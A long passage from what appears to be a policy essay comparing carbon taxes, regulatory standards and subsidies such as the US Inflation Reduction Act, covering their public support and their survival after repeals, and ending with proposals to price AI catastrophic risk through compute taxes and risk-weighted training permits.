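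The way governments paid the rebates probably contributed. Switzerland deducts its rebate from health insurance bills, and Canada at first paid through tax returns, whereas drivers see the price of petrol every week. Jiang and colleagues cite other research in which returning the revenue does increase support, especially when the payment is easy to see. Rebates are still worth paying because they protect poorer households. But real programmes give little reason to expect rebates to win over opponents. Canada ended its consumer charge in 2025 even though most of the money went back to households.

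### Carbon taxes and the popularity of governments

In April 2026, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* found that 58% of registered voters would rather vote for a candidate who supports action on global warming, and 14% for one who opposes it. Such answers poorly predict how people vote on a particular tax. Voters in Washington State, which *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* studies, rejected carbon tax proposals in 2016 and 2018. ProMarket reports on research that attributes much of voters' dislike of carbon taxes to ideology, which is consistent with the wide gap between liberals and conservatives in the Yale survey.

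Referendums on a single tax are rare, so most of the evidence concerns governments' general popularity. In *Are climate change policies politically costly?*, Furceri, Ganslmeier and Ostry (2023) compared yearly changes in the strictness of climate policy, as measured by the OECD, with a rating of each government's popular support in 30 countries between 2001 and 2015. Market-based policies such as emission taxes reduced support, while other policies such as emission limits had no clear effect.

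In a 2021 version of the study, Furceri and colleagues estimated that a major tightening of climate policy lowered popular support by about 10%. They suspected that voters notice a higher fuel price more readily than a limit on a factory. Their diesel results support this explanation. Diesel taxes had no significant effect on popularity, but non-market rules on diesel reduced it, perhaps because such rules can keep cars out of city centres. Voters are therefore likely to blame the government for a standard that stops them from driving to work.

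Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because an unpopular government might tighten climate policy when it has little support left to lose, while another might wait until it is popular enough to take the risk. Furceri and colleagues tried to solve this by using the number of floods worldwide and the length of each country's coastline to predict when governments would tighten policy, and they still found a loss of support. The method works only if floods affect a government's popularity solely through climate policy, which seems doubtful when the floods are in its own country.

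The main measure in the study by Furceri and colleagues is a popularity rating, although the study is often cited as evidence that carbon taxes lose elections. They also checked vote shares, and found that a major tightening of climate policy reduced governing parties' share by more than 7 percentage points. However, that result is based on only 108 observations and combines all climate policies, so it can't show that voters punish taxes more than standards. Their "market-based" category also includes feed-in tariffs, which subsidise renewable power.

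The political cost also depended on circumstances, appearing when oil prices were high, before elections, in countries that relied heavily on dirty energy, and where inequality was high or social insurance weak. Bruegel's *Climate policies carry political costs, but those costs can be mitigated* (2024) concludes that governments can use rules such as emission limits where taxes are politically impossible. The same results suggest that a government could introduce a carbon tax fairly safely when fuel is cheap and social insurance is generous, though voters might still turn against it when fuel prices rise again.

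### The Inflation Reduction Act in the 2024 election

*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) finds no consistent electoral reward or punishment for the private investment that the IRA brought to counties. It compares changes in voting in counties that received this investment with changes in similar counties that didn't, across elections for president, Congress and governor. The IRA should have been easier to sell to voters than a carbon tax, because it brought factories and jobs to particular places and spread its costs thinly across taxpayers.

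The political scientist Ryan Pike also found no general effect. But *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment* (Pike 2025) estimates that investment moved the vote 2 to 3 percentage points towards the Democrats in counties exposed to both import competition and the cost of cutting emissions. His explanation is that a battery factory means more to a Michigan town that has lost car plants than it would to Silicon Valley. Within such counties in Michigan, the Democratic vote also fell with distance from the new projects, a pattern he didn't find in other counties that received investment.

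Pike had a theoretical reason for choosing this group of counties and found a similar shift in surveys of individual voters, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But a researcher who divides counties in enough ways will eventually find a group that moved, so the pattern needs to recur in another election before a party relies on it. Counties with large emissions from fossil fuel production didn't move towards the Democrats, so investment there seems to have won over few of the people with most to lose from climate policy.

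Whether the general result is a failure depends on what subsidies are meant to achieve. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* argues that the lack of a backlash was a significant achievement, since nobody seriously blames the tax credits for the Democrats' defeat. That is a fair point, given the political damage carbon taxes do. But the law's designers also hoped that its beneficiaries would vote to protect it, and there is little sign that they did.

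### Who got the credit

Voters can reward a politician for a factory only if they notice it and connect it with that politician. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, tested both steps with three online surveys of 5,026 American adults in 2024. Only 27% said there had been a new clean energy investment in their community in the past year. People living closest to new projects were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed one than people living furthest away in the same state.

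However, they were no more likely to hold President Biden responsible. The surveys were large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 7 points, but not a smaller one. Nationally, 49% of respondents thought their governor was very or extremely responsible for clean energy investment in their state, compared with 41% for Biden. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that the gap was small among Democrats (55% for the governor and 53% for Biden) and larger among Republicans (46% and 31%).

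The question's wording may have helped the governors, because it asked people to think about their state. But governors also did more to claim the credit. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 clean energy factories and found that governors commented on many more of them than the Biden administration did. Republican governors spoke about 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies thanked many people, most often governors and local officials. Even the administration mentioned the bipartisan 2021 infrastructure law more often than the IRA in its statements.

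Biden's officials may have kept quiet on purpose, because a factory with the president's name on it could have become a target in a Republican state. In an interview with Heatmap, Gazmararian discussed this as a trade-off between taking credit for a policy and making it last.

Voters who didn't credit the IRA were sometimes right. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd describe interviews around two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky. Nearly everyone they met welcomed the jobs, but most didn't think the plants depended on federal money. Ford had announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the IRA existed, and both states had offered large incentives. Bistline and Watten estimated that some clean power investment would also have happened without the law's tax credits, so its supporters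 were claiming credit for some projects it hadn't caused. But the people interviewed were too confident that nothing could stop the plants. In December 2025 Ford said it would move both away from electric cars and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

### Companies, unions and neighbours

The coalition argument for subsidies mainly concerned companies, so the lack of a response from voters doesn't refute it. Gazmararian and colleagues conclude that if green investment builds political support, it will more likely do so through organised groups than through public opinion.

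Opponents can organise too, and may do so sooner. When Ford chose Marshall, Michigan, neighbours who disliked the project already lived there, while most of the plant's future workers had yet to move nearby. In August 2024, three candidates who campaigned against local officials' support for the plant replaced the township's treasurer and both trustees. Bergquist and Shepherd found no comparable backlash in Kentucky, where the state had bought the site decades earlier and the surrounding community had no elected officials to vote out. The clearest supporters of federal policy were leaders of construction and electrical unions, but their members may have little reason to defend a particular factory because they move from job to job.

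Organised interests and the public can also oppose different instruments. A tax on power companies is almost as acceptable to the public as a standard, but the companies that would pay it have the means to fight it. Companies do not formally pay a consumer tax, but voters object to it. The choice of instrument therefore depends on which opponents a government can better withstand, as well as on what most people prefer.

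### Costs that voters don't see

A carbon tax looks more expensive than it is because the government could return much of what people pay, while the cost of a regulatory standard is hidden in prices. Lucas argues in *Voter Psychology and the Carbon Tax* that some features of the tax put people off, but that relying on subsidies and regulations alone could make cutting emissions extremely expensive.

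A standard, the less visible instrument, may still be the better choice. If people support any cut up to the size they prefer, Jiang and colleagues' results imply that a majority would accept a cut of about 5% through a consumer tax, or 15% through a standard. Firms A and B together emitted 20 tonnes, so the tax would cut 1 tonne at a cost of $3.75, while a standard requiring equal cuts from both firms would cut 3 tonnes for $45. If each tonne does $60 of damage, the net benefit is about $56 for the tax and $135 for the standard. A carbon price could make the same 3-tonne cut for about $34, but voters wouldn't accept a cut that large through a consumer tax.

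In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues use a formal model to show that political limits alone can push a carbon price below the damage from emissions, and that voters' poor grasp of economics can then lead a government to choose a standard instead.

Hidden costs are bad for democracy, even when the policy does more good than harm. If people don't know they are paying for a rule, they can't judge whether it is worth the money or vote out a government that wastes it. Making the cost visible doesn't guarantee an informed choice, as the French survey showed, but a government can at least publish what a standard is likely to add to household bills. It may not need to hide much of the cost, since the public would accept nearly the same cut in emissions from a tax on power companies as from a standard. Hiding costs can also lose a government support. The IRA worked through tax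 credits to private companies, so taxpayers hardly noticed what they were paying, and many people who lived near the new factories didn't know whom to credit for them.

### Evidence still missing

A better test of rebates would vary how real households receive them. A government could send some households a clearly labelled monthly payment and give others the same sum as a tax deduction, then compare their support for the carbon price over several years. If support rose only among those who got the monthly payment, the weak results from Canada and Switzerland would mainly reflect poor delivery. If it rose in neither group, advocates could no longer count on rebates to raise support.

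Gazmararian and colleagues suggest experiments that randomly vary what politicians say about a project, to test whether Biden could have won more credit by claiming credit more openly. Fesenfeld and Maissen (2026) have registered a survey experiment in *The Electoral Effects of Green Industrial Policies* to separate economic motives for rewarding IRA projects from motives based on identity. The experiment distinguishes factories from wind and solar farms, which may bring fewer permanent jobs. Cancelled projects could provide another test, because people may notice the loss of a planned factory more than they noticed its announcement.

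To compare taxes with standards, researchers would need to look at election results after governments adopted policies of similar strictness, and record changes in fuel prices at the time. If standards lost governments fewer votes than a carbon tax that raised household costs by the same amount, the way people pay would matter more than the amount. If the difference disappeared, much of the political advantage of standards would come from their being weaker or raising prices less.

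## Which instruments survive a change of government?

A climate policy has to last for decades to change what companies build. Few companies will close a coal plant or open a battery factory because of a law they expect the next government to scrap. Recent repeals in the United States have weakened the case that standards and subsidies outlast carbon taxes, as many of their advocates believe. Within 20 months of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, the country had ended or restricted its largest climate subsidies and repealed most of its federal emission standards. Norway and Sweden have kept their carbon taxes since 1991, under governments of both left and right. Earlier evidence seemed to support the advocates, because Australia scrapped its carbon price after two years while the US wind credit had survived, with a few lapses, since 1992.

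### Two forecasts for the Inflation Reduction Act

On the day of the November 2024 election, the legal scholar Dan Farber argued in Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks* that subsidies are harder to repeal than regulations. He reasoned, as in the coalition argument for green industrial policy, that subsidies create industries that then defend them. He also had some evidence from Congress, where 18 House Republicans had warned Speaker Mike Johnson in August against repealing the IRA's tax credits. Johnson later said he would use a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer. Farber accepted that a Republican sweep might still bring repeal, but thought this increasingly unlikely. He was far more certain that Trump would roll back Joe Biden's regulations.

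Two months later, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy subsidies*, tried to identify the Republicans who might save the credits. They scored each House member on the clean energy investment that companies had announced in the district, how closely contested the seat was, and the member's environmental voting record. They found 32 possible opponents of a broad repeal, including 14 who had signed the August letter and were still in the House. Republicans had a majority of three seats at most, so a few rebels would be enough to block a repeal.

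Republican districts had attracted about $327 billion of the $421 billion in announced investment. Mihan and Fankhauser concluded that House leaders would find it difficult to repeal much of the law and would probably settle for a few narrow cuts, such as ending the electric car credits. But they warned that party leaders might pressure even signatories of the letter into voting for repeal. Their conclusion is also open to doubt because, in their data, only two of the 25 Republicans with the most investment in their districts had signed.

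### How Congress cut the credits

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chair of the tax-writing committee in defence of the IRA's tax credits. By May, only 14 of them repeated their support in a joint statement. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reports that 13 of the 14 voted for the bill on 22 May, and the other missed the vote but had intended to support it. The bill passed by 215 votes to 214, so any one of the 14 could have defeated it by voting no. One of the 13, Buddy Carter of Georgia, had seven IRA-linked projects in his district, with 4,462 jobs.

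Another 38 Republicans had signed a letter calling for full repeal. The law professor David Spence found that 28 of them represented districts at least 10 percentage points more Republican than the country. Members in such seats have more to fear from a Republican challenger than from a Democrat. Only ten of the 38 had IRA projects in their districts, so local investment may have influenced what members asked for, even though it didn't change their votes. In the final negotiations, House leaders deepened the cuts to satisfy the hardliners.

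The credits were also a small part of a bill about tax cuts and public health insurance. A Republican who wanted to save them had to vote against most of Trump's domestic programme. The Senate passed its version 51–50 on 1 July, and the House approved that version 218–214 two days later. Only two House Republicans voted against it. One of them, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, was on Mihan and Fankhauser's list, but they had recorded no clean energy investment in his district, and he objected mainly to the health insurance cuts.

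Trump signed the OBBBA on 4 July 2025. The law didn't treat all the credits alike, as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* explains. It ended the credits for new, used and commercial electric vehicles after September 2025, and it phases out the credits for wind and solar farms over about two years. To qualify, wind and solar developers must either have started construction by 4 July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027. The House had wanted to give them only 60 days to start, so the industry's supporters in the Senate won them more time.

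Congress shortened other credits. Clean hydrogen projects must start construction by the end of 2027 to qualify, five years earlier than under the IRA. The credits for making batteries and processing critical minerals will end in the early 2030s. New rules also exclude many companies with ties to China and a few other countries.

Nuclear power kept its credits, and new reactors can still get the full amount if construction starts by 2033. The credit for pumping captured CO2 into an oilfield to force out more oil rose to $85 a tonne, the same as for storing the gas permanently. The economist Noah Kaufman, who wrote the center's assessment of wind and solar, points out that the OBBBA largely spared technologies that still supply little energy, such as advanced nuclear and geothermal power. Supporting them costs the government much less than supporting wind and solar did, since wind and solar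 supply most new American generating capacity.

The OBBBA also weakened US fuel economy standards. The standards rest on a 1975 law and still formally apply, but Congress removed the penalties for missing them, so carmakers now have little reason to buy credits from companies that beat their targets. This took revenue from Tesla, one of the main companies with a reason to defend the standards. Tesla earned $595 million from selling regulatory credits worldwide in the first quarter of 2025.

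Grants already awarded were harder to withdraw. The OBBBA rescinded most of the IRA's grant and loan programmes, but a federal appeals court has stopped the administration from freezing $20 billion in clean energy grants, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*. Recipients with a signed agreement can ask a court to enforce it, whereas a developer who hoped to claim a tax credit in 2030 has no agreement to enforce.

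### The repeal of federal standards

Most federal climate standards in the United States are agency rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits under the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed decades ago. For vehicles, these limits depended on the endangerment finding, the agency's formal conclusion in 2009 that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles contribute to air pollution that endangers public health and welfare. The finding followed a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that greenhouse gases could fall under the act.

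On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded its endangerment finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, back to the 2012 model year, as Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* sets out. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act had never allowed such standards. It didn't dispute climate science, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. If the courts agree that the agency has no power to set the standards, only Congress can bring them back, whereas the next administration could have written new ones if the EPA had merely judged the old ones too strict.

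Biden's 2024 power plant rules would have required coal plants to eliminate nearly all their CO2 emissions by 2039 or close, and would have limited emissions from new gas plants. On 14 September 2026 the EPA repealed most of these rules, mainly because it no longer accepted that carbon capture could be ready at the scale and speed they required. It also proposed to repeal all the remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants, arguing that Congress never authorised them (EPA, 2026).

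The EPA had changed its view of the costs as well as the law. According to NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions*, the agency forecast that its 2024 rules would bring $390 billion in climate and health benefits, more than 20 times the cost to industry. In 2026 it forecast that repeal would save up to $310 billion. NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the vehicle repeal, also notes that the rules required no major changes from plant owners until 2032.

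Barack Obama's administration issued standards for existing power plants in 2015, Trump's replaced them with weaker ones in 2019, and Biden's issued its own in 2024. None of these standards lasted long enough to make an existing coal plant cut its emissions.

Opponents have challenged both repeals in the federal appeals court in Washington. A coalition of health and environmental groups filed the first case over the vehicle repeal on 18 February 2026. Massachusetts and 21 other states followed in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*. The case has moved slowly, partly because environmental groups asked for a 90-day delay so that the agency could reconsider. By mid-August the court still hadn't set a timetable for written arguments on the main questions, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post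 on the blog Watts Up With That?, which opposes climate regulation. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that legal observers expect the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, which may be more sympathetic to the agency.

Twenty-one states and four cities sued on 1 October over the repeal of climate rules for power plants (Plumer 2026, *States Sue Over Trump’s Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*). The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, and the court had not ruled by 3 November (Jones 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

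Many of the companies that the standards regulated don't want them back. Carmakers asked the court in June not to reinstate the vehicle standards (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). They said they would have to restrict sales of petrol and diesel vehicles to comply. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported repeal of the power plant rules based on carbon capture (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*).

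Farber was therefore wrong to think that repeal of the IRA's credits was unlikely, but his comparison of the credits with the standards was a little more accurate. The federal government repealed all of the vehicle standards and most of the power plant standards, while several of the tax credits survived. However, Congress cut the credits less than six months after Trump took office, while the agency took 13 months to repeal the vehicle standards and almost 20 to repeal the power plant standards. An agency has to publish a proposal, consider comments and prepare a defence in court, so a Congress controlled by one party can move faster.

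State standards have lasted better. Most states that adopted renewable energy requirements still have them, although West Virginia repealed its own in 2015.

### Carbon prices that ended and carbon prices that lasted

Australia began charging its largest emitters for their CO2 in July 2012. *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada* (Logg-Scarvell, 2025) describes how the conservative leader, Tony Abbott, made a "blood oath" to repeal the carbon price, which he called a tax on everything. He claimed the price would wipe a steelmaking town off the map, and an ally warned that a leg of lamb would cost $100. The Labor government had cut income taxes and helped poorer households with energy bills, but it failed to connect these benefits with the carbon price. Abbott won the 2013 election, and parliament repealed the price in July 2014.

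Carbon pricing later returned to Australia in a less visible form. The conservatives set emission limits for large industrial sites through the Safeguard Mechanism, but hardly used them. Officials kept the policy available, and Labor tightened the limits after winning the 2022 election and made the mechanism the country's leading climate policy. It now works much like a tradable performance standard.

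In 2018, Canada passed a law with two carbon prices. One was a charge on fuel that households paid directly, and the other applied to industrial emissions above a limit per unit of output. Conservative politicians campaigned against the fuel charge for years and largely ignored the industrial price. The fuel charge rose every April, from C$20 a tonne in 2019 to C$80 in 2024, which gave its opponents a reason to protest each year. Logg-Scarvell thinks the separate industrial system helped the policy last longer, because it kept big companies out of the campaign. Many of them came to support it because they wanted stable rules.

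The Liberals both introduced and ended the Canadian fuel charge. They won two elections with it in place, then dropped it in April 2025 under a new leader, Mark Carney, weeks before winning a third. The law let the cabinet set the rate, so Carney could reduce it to zero without waiting for parliament. On the same day, British Columbia ended its own consumer carbon tax, which had been in place since 2008 and had survived a change of governing party in 2017.

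Europe's emissions trading system is the main example of a durable carbon price. It has outlasted dozens of national governments since it began in 2005. Companies received most allowances free in the early years, and a surplus pushed the price below €5 a tonne in 2013. For years the system remained in law but did little to change investment. The EU tightened it in 2018, and the price rose to many times its 2013 level. In 2026, as industry complained about costs, the EU agreed to let companies keep free allowances for longer but kept the system in place.

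The EU has been more cautious about households. In 2023 it adopted a second emissions trading system for heating and road fuel, to start in 2027. Several governments feared a reaction like France's yellow vest protests, and in late 2025 the EU agreed to delay the start until 2028. France still collects its carbon tax but has frozen the rate since those protests.

Trading systems can also end quickly. Ontario's had run for only 18 months when a new Conservative premier, Doug Ford, cancelled it in 2018. New Jersey left RGGI, the north-eastern states' trading system, at the end of 2011 under a Republican governor and rejoined in 2020 under a Democrat. But in Washington State, 62% of voters rejected repealing the cap-and-trade law in November 2024, although the state's voters had twice turned down a carbon tax.

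Asian governments have recently added several emissions trading systems, but few have been tested by a change of government. South Korea's began in 2015 and has survived presidents from both main parties. China, whose national system dates from 2021, and Viet Nam have no competitive elections that could bring an opponent to power. Japan's and India's systems are too new to judge. Most of these systems give companies nearly all their allowances free or set limits per unit of output, so voters have little to notice. Even with Canada's repeal, more carbon pricing policies were in force worldwide in 2026 than a year earlier.

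| Instrument | Legal basis | Who pays | Who benefits | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian carbon price | Statute | Large emitters, then their customers | Treasury; compensated households and firms | Parliament repealed it in 2014 |
| Canadian fuel charge | Statute, with rates set by cabinet | Drivers and households | Households, through rebates | Cabinet ended it in April 2025 |
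| Canadian industrial price | The same statute | Firms above their limit | Firms below their limit | In force |
| EU trading system | EU directive | Power companies and industry | National treasuries; firms with free allowances | In force since 2005, with some loosening |
| EU heating and road fuel system | EU directive | Fuel suppliers, then households | National treasuries and a social fund | Start delayed from 2027 to 2028 |
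| US vehicle standards | Agency rule | Carmakers and car buyers | Makers of electric cars | Agency repealed them in February 2026; in court |
| US power plant standards of 2024 | Agency rule | Owners of coal and new gas plants | Mainly the public | Agency repealed most in September 2026; in court |
| IRA electric car credits | Statute | Taxpayers | Car buyers and carmakers | Congress ended them in 2025 |
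| IRA wind and solar credits | Statute | Taxpayers | Developers and their investors | In phase-out |
| IRA nuclear and carbon capture credits | Statute | Taxpayers | Nuclear and oil companies, among others | In force, with more generous terms for some carbon capture |

### What remains after a repeal

Some of a policy's effects can outlast its repeal. Suppose the $40 carbon tax on the first coal plant in the earlier example lasts five years before a new government abolishes it. A third of the owner's emissions cuts came from better maintenance and a refitted turbine, and the rest from burning some gas in place of coal. After repeal, the owner goes back to coal because gas costs more. The refitted turbine stays, so up to a third of the cuts survive.

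A subsidised wind farm would keep more of its effect, because it has no fuel to buy and will run for decades after the subsidy ends. If battery makers have also learned to produce more cheaply, a new government can't undo that. A standard that takes effect years after it becomes law is the most vulnerable to repeal. The 2024 power plant rules required no major changes before 2032, so they had produced almost nothing except plans when they were repealed.

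*Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026) compares two modeled paths for the US power sector from 2025 to 2035, one with the IRA's credits and the power plant standards, and the other with the OBBBA and no standards. In a summary for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, Bermel reports that the second path keeps 74% of the new clean capacity and 67% of the emission cuts. She tested whether at least half of the clean electricity benefits would survive, and they did for every technology except onshore wind.

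Less than three-quarters of the IRA's own effect survives in these figures, because companies would have built some of the capacity without any subsidy. Bistline and Watten put that share at 28% to 72% of clean power investment. As a rough guide, suppose the same range applies to capacity. If companies would have built 28% anyway, the policies account for the other 72%, and the new path keeps 46 of those 72 percentage points, or about 64%. If companies would have built 72% anyway, the new path keeps only 2 of the remaining 28 points, or about 7%. Bermel's result is therefore good news about the energy transition but much weaker evidence that subsidies have lasting effects.

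Her comparison also combines the loss of subsidies with the loss of standards. The deepest emission cuts on the IRA path came from standards that would have closed coal plants sooner. On the OBBBA path, coal plants retire more slowly and existing gas plants run more. New wind and solar farms can meet growing demand without replacing any of this fossil power. This helps explain why a larger share of the clean capacity survives than of the emission cuts.

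The model omits later actions by the Trump administration, which has frozen permits, halted projects under construction and raised tariffs. All of these push clean construction below the modelled path. Bermel thinks rising demand for electricity and the falling cost of clean power will more than make up for this. She also argues that the IRA path was never fully achievable, because developers couldn't get enough transmission lines. Both judgements are plausible, but neither comes from the model.

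Repeal can also make later climate policy more expensive. Investors who have seen Congress withdraw a ten-year credit after three years will probably want a higher return before relying on the next one. Luo and colleagues found that stopping and restarting subsidies would raise the carbon price needed later.

### Why some policies last

Writing a policy into statute gives less protection than its supporters hoped. The American credits, the Australian carbon price and the Canadian fuel charge all rested on acts of parliament or Congress. A statute helps most when different parties control different parts of the government, because a president can start to repeal an agency rule without Congress but needs both houses to repeal a law. When one party controls everything, as in the United States in 2025, that protection depends on a few votes. Democrats passed the IRA with a simple majority through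 budget reconciliation, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut it.

The EU's carbon market has more protection because no single government can repeal it. An amendment needs a proposal from the European Commission, a majority of the European Parliament, and the support of member states with most of the EU's population. A hostile government can press for changes, as several have, but it can't leave the system without leaving the EU. Britain did leave, but it replaced the EU system with its own and now plans to link the two.

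Visible household costs make repeal more likely. The best evidence comes from Canada, where two carbon prices operated under the same law and the same politicians. The price that people saw at the petrol pump ended, and the industrial price continued. The EU fits the same pattern, because it delayed its heating and fuel system while keeping the older one for industry. But Canadian companies paid the industrial price only on emissions above a limit, so its lower cost may also have helped it last. Visibility doesn't decide the outcome alone. Congress cut the IRA's credits even though they added nothing to anybody's energy bill, while Norway and Sweden have kept easily visible fuel taxes for 35 years.

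Organised beneficiaries helped protect their credits when they had influence with the party in power. Oil companies, biofuel producers and the nuclear industry kept or improved their credits under a Republican Congress. Wind, solar and electric car companies had invested far more in Republican districts than in Democratic ones, but the members for those districts voted with their party. The coalition argument depends on members of Congress defending local factories, but in 2025 loyalty to Trump proved stronger. Beneficiaries may still have had some influence in the Senate, which gave wind and solar developers more time than the House had, possibly in part because four senators had worried about the credits.

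Revenue gives finance ministries a reason to defend a carbon price. Most of the money from the EU system goes to national governments, which would have to replace it if they abolished the system. Canada's fuel charge lacked this protection because the government returned most of the revenue to households and could end the rebates along with the charge. However, a determined government can accept the loss. Australia's government gave up several billion dollars a year when it abolished its carbon price, and it kept paying much of the compensation.

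Budget pressure, by contrast, can lead governments to repeal subsidies. Republicans needed savings to help pay for tax cuts, and the IRA's credits had no overall limit, so the more companies claimed them, the more Congress could save by ending them. A subsidy can therefore become more vulnerable as it succeeds, unless its beneficiaries gain political influence faster than its cost grows.

Past investment does more to protect existing projects than to protect the law that encouraged them. Wind farms that already qualify for the production credit will collect it for their full ten years, so their owners lose nothing when Congress ends it for new projects. Some may gain from having fewer competitors. Companies that have invested to meet a standard have a stronger reason to defend it, because repeal lets rivals avoid the same expense. But carmakers opposed the return of the vehicle standards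 even after spending heavily on electric models, because compliance would have required much more spending.

Party conflict is the explanation that best fits the repeals. No Republican in Congress voted for the IRA, and no Democrat voted for the OBBBA. In Australia and Canada, conservative leaders made opposition to carbon pricing central to their campaigns. Where the main parties have broadly accepted a carbon price, as in Sweden, Norway and Britain, it has usually survived elections. But the policy itself partly causes this conflict. Abbott attacked the carbon price because he thought a visible charge would be unpopular. He might have left a cheaper or less noticeable policy alone.

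Logg-Scarvell concludes from Australia and Canada that Western governments can't rely only on policies that impose costs. The American repeals suggest they can't rely only on subsidies either. Both of her cases were repeals of carbon prices, so they can't show how often carbon prices survive.

All these explanations rest on about a dozen policies, too few to separate six possible causes. The policies aren't independent either. One bill cut all the IRA credits, one administration repealed both sets of federal standards, and British Columbia ended its tax when Canada ended its charge. The national repeals happened in three English-speaking federations with large fossil fuel industries, where elections are usually between two main parties. Sweden and Norway elect their parliaments by proportional representation, and their governments are usually coalitions or depend on other parties' support,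 which makes sudden reversals less likely. Sweden's carbon tax might have lasted because of the country's political system, and a tax with the same design might not survive one change of government in Australia.

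## Proposals to put a price on AI risk

Carbon prices are hard to pass and sometimes hard to keep, but governments can at least measure what they are charging for. A tonne of CO2 does about the same harm whoever emits it, and regulators can calculate a power plant's emissions from its fuel records. AI risk has no such unit. The danger that an AI model will help terrorists build a biological weapon is an externality, like CO2 from a coal plant, but nobody can say how much of that danger a company produced last year.

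Suppose two companies train equally capable models with the same amount of compute. One sells access to its model and cuts off users who ask for help with pathogens. The other publishes its model for anyone to download and alter. The risks probably differ despite the equal compute, because risk depends on what the models can do, who uses them and how well potential victims are protected. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) call estimates of the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative.

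The missing unit also rules out Baumol and Oates's method of raising a tax until polluters meet a chosen target. A regulator can count emissions every year, but a government that wanted to keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below one in 10,000 would learn very little from a year without one. Even if the true chance were one in 100, about 99 years out of 100 would pass without a catastrophe.

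Proposals to price AI risk therefore charge for something that somebody can observe or at least estimate.

| Proposal | What the developer pays for | When it pays | Who judges the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Compute, electricity, sales or profits | As it trains or sells | Legislators, when they set the rate |
| Risk-weighted permits | Compute, adjusted for safety | Before a training run | Evaluators |
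| Liability with punitive damages | Harm done, and worse harm risked | After an accident | Judges and juries |
| Compulsory insurance | Expected claims | Every year | Insurers |
| Catastrophe bonds | Expected losses to investors | Every year | Investors, guided by a safety index |

### Taxes on compute, tokens and profits

Faivre and Cen compare several possible taxes. One would apply to tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Sellers could collect it from their customers, but it would not cover the training of new models, and a business could avoid it by building its own model. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing would cover training too, but the largest developers could avoid it by owning their data centres, unless the government also taxed their internal use. A tax on data centres' electricity would cover all of these uses, but developers could avoid it by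 moving their computing to another state or country.

These taxes suit harms that grow with the amount of computing, such as the strain that data centres put on local power grids. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Taxes on compute fit catastrophic risk poorly because they raise the cost of compute for safety work at the same rate as compute for anything else. If a government taxes compute at 10%, a developer that spends $500 million on compute for a training run owes $50 million. If it then spends another $40 million on compute to test the model for dangerous abilities, it owes $4 million more.

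A government could try to target the tax better by taxing only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but Faivre and Cen expect companies to restructure their work to stay just below the limit. It could also charge less for models that do well on standard safety tests, but developers might learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer. Faivre and Cen suggest addressing the dangers of very large models with a tax on unusually high profits, which wouldn't require officials to decide which models are dangerous. However, it would give a developer little reason to choose a safer model over a riskier one that earned the same profit.

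The better argument for an AI tax is that it would raise revenue. Faivre and Cen would use the money for public oversight, which has little funding. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI testing. Faivre and Cen also point out that Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, as it did with the Inflation Reduction Act.

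### Permits for training runs

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a version of cap-and-trade that takes some account of safety. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them. Developers would need tradable permits for each unit of compute. Independent evaluators would test each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits a run requires.

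Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits, and developers C and D each plan a run of 40 units of compute. C has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 20 permits. D has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it needs 80. At $5 million a permit, C pays $100 million and D pays $400 million. If D could bring its multiplier down to 1 by spending $150 million on security and testing, it would need only 40 permits and would spend $200 million less on them. The net saving of $50 million gives D a reason to become safer, which a plain tax on compute wouldn't.

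Suppose the evaluators are wrong and D's new safeguards don't work. D hands in 40 permits for a run that should have needed 80. A third developer, with a correct multiplier of 1, buys the remaining 40 permits and trains another model with 40 units. Measured in permits, the three runs carry a risk of 20 + 80 + 40, or 140, under a cap of 100. Trading can therefore increase the total risk when an evaluation is mistaken, whereas in a carbon market the tonne that one plant cuts offsets the tonne that another emits.

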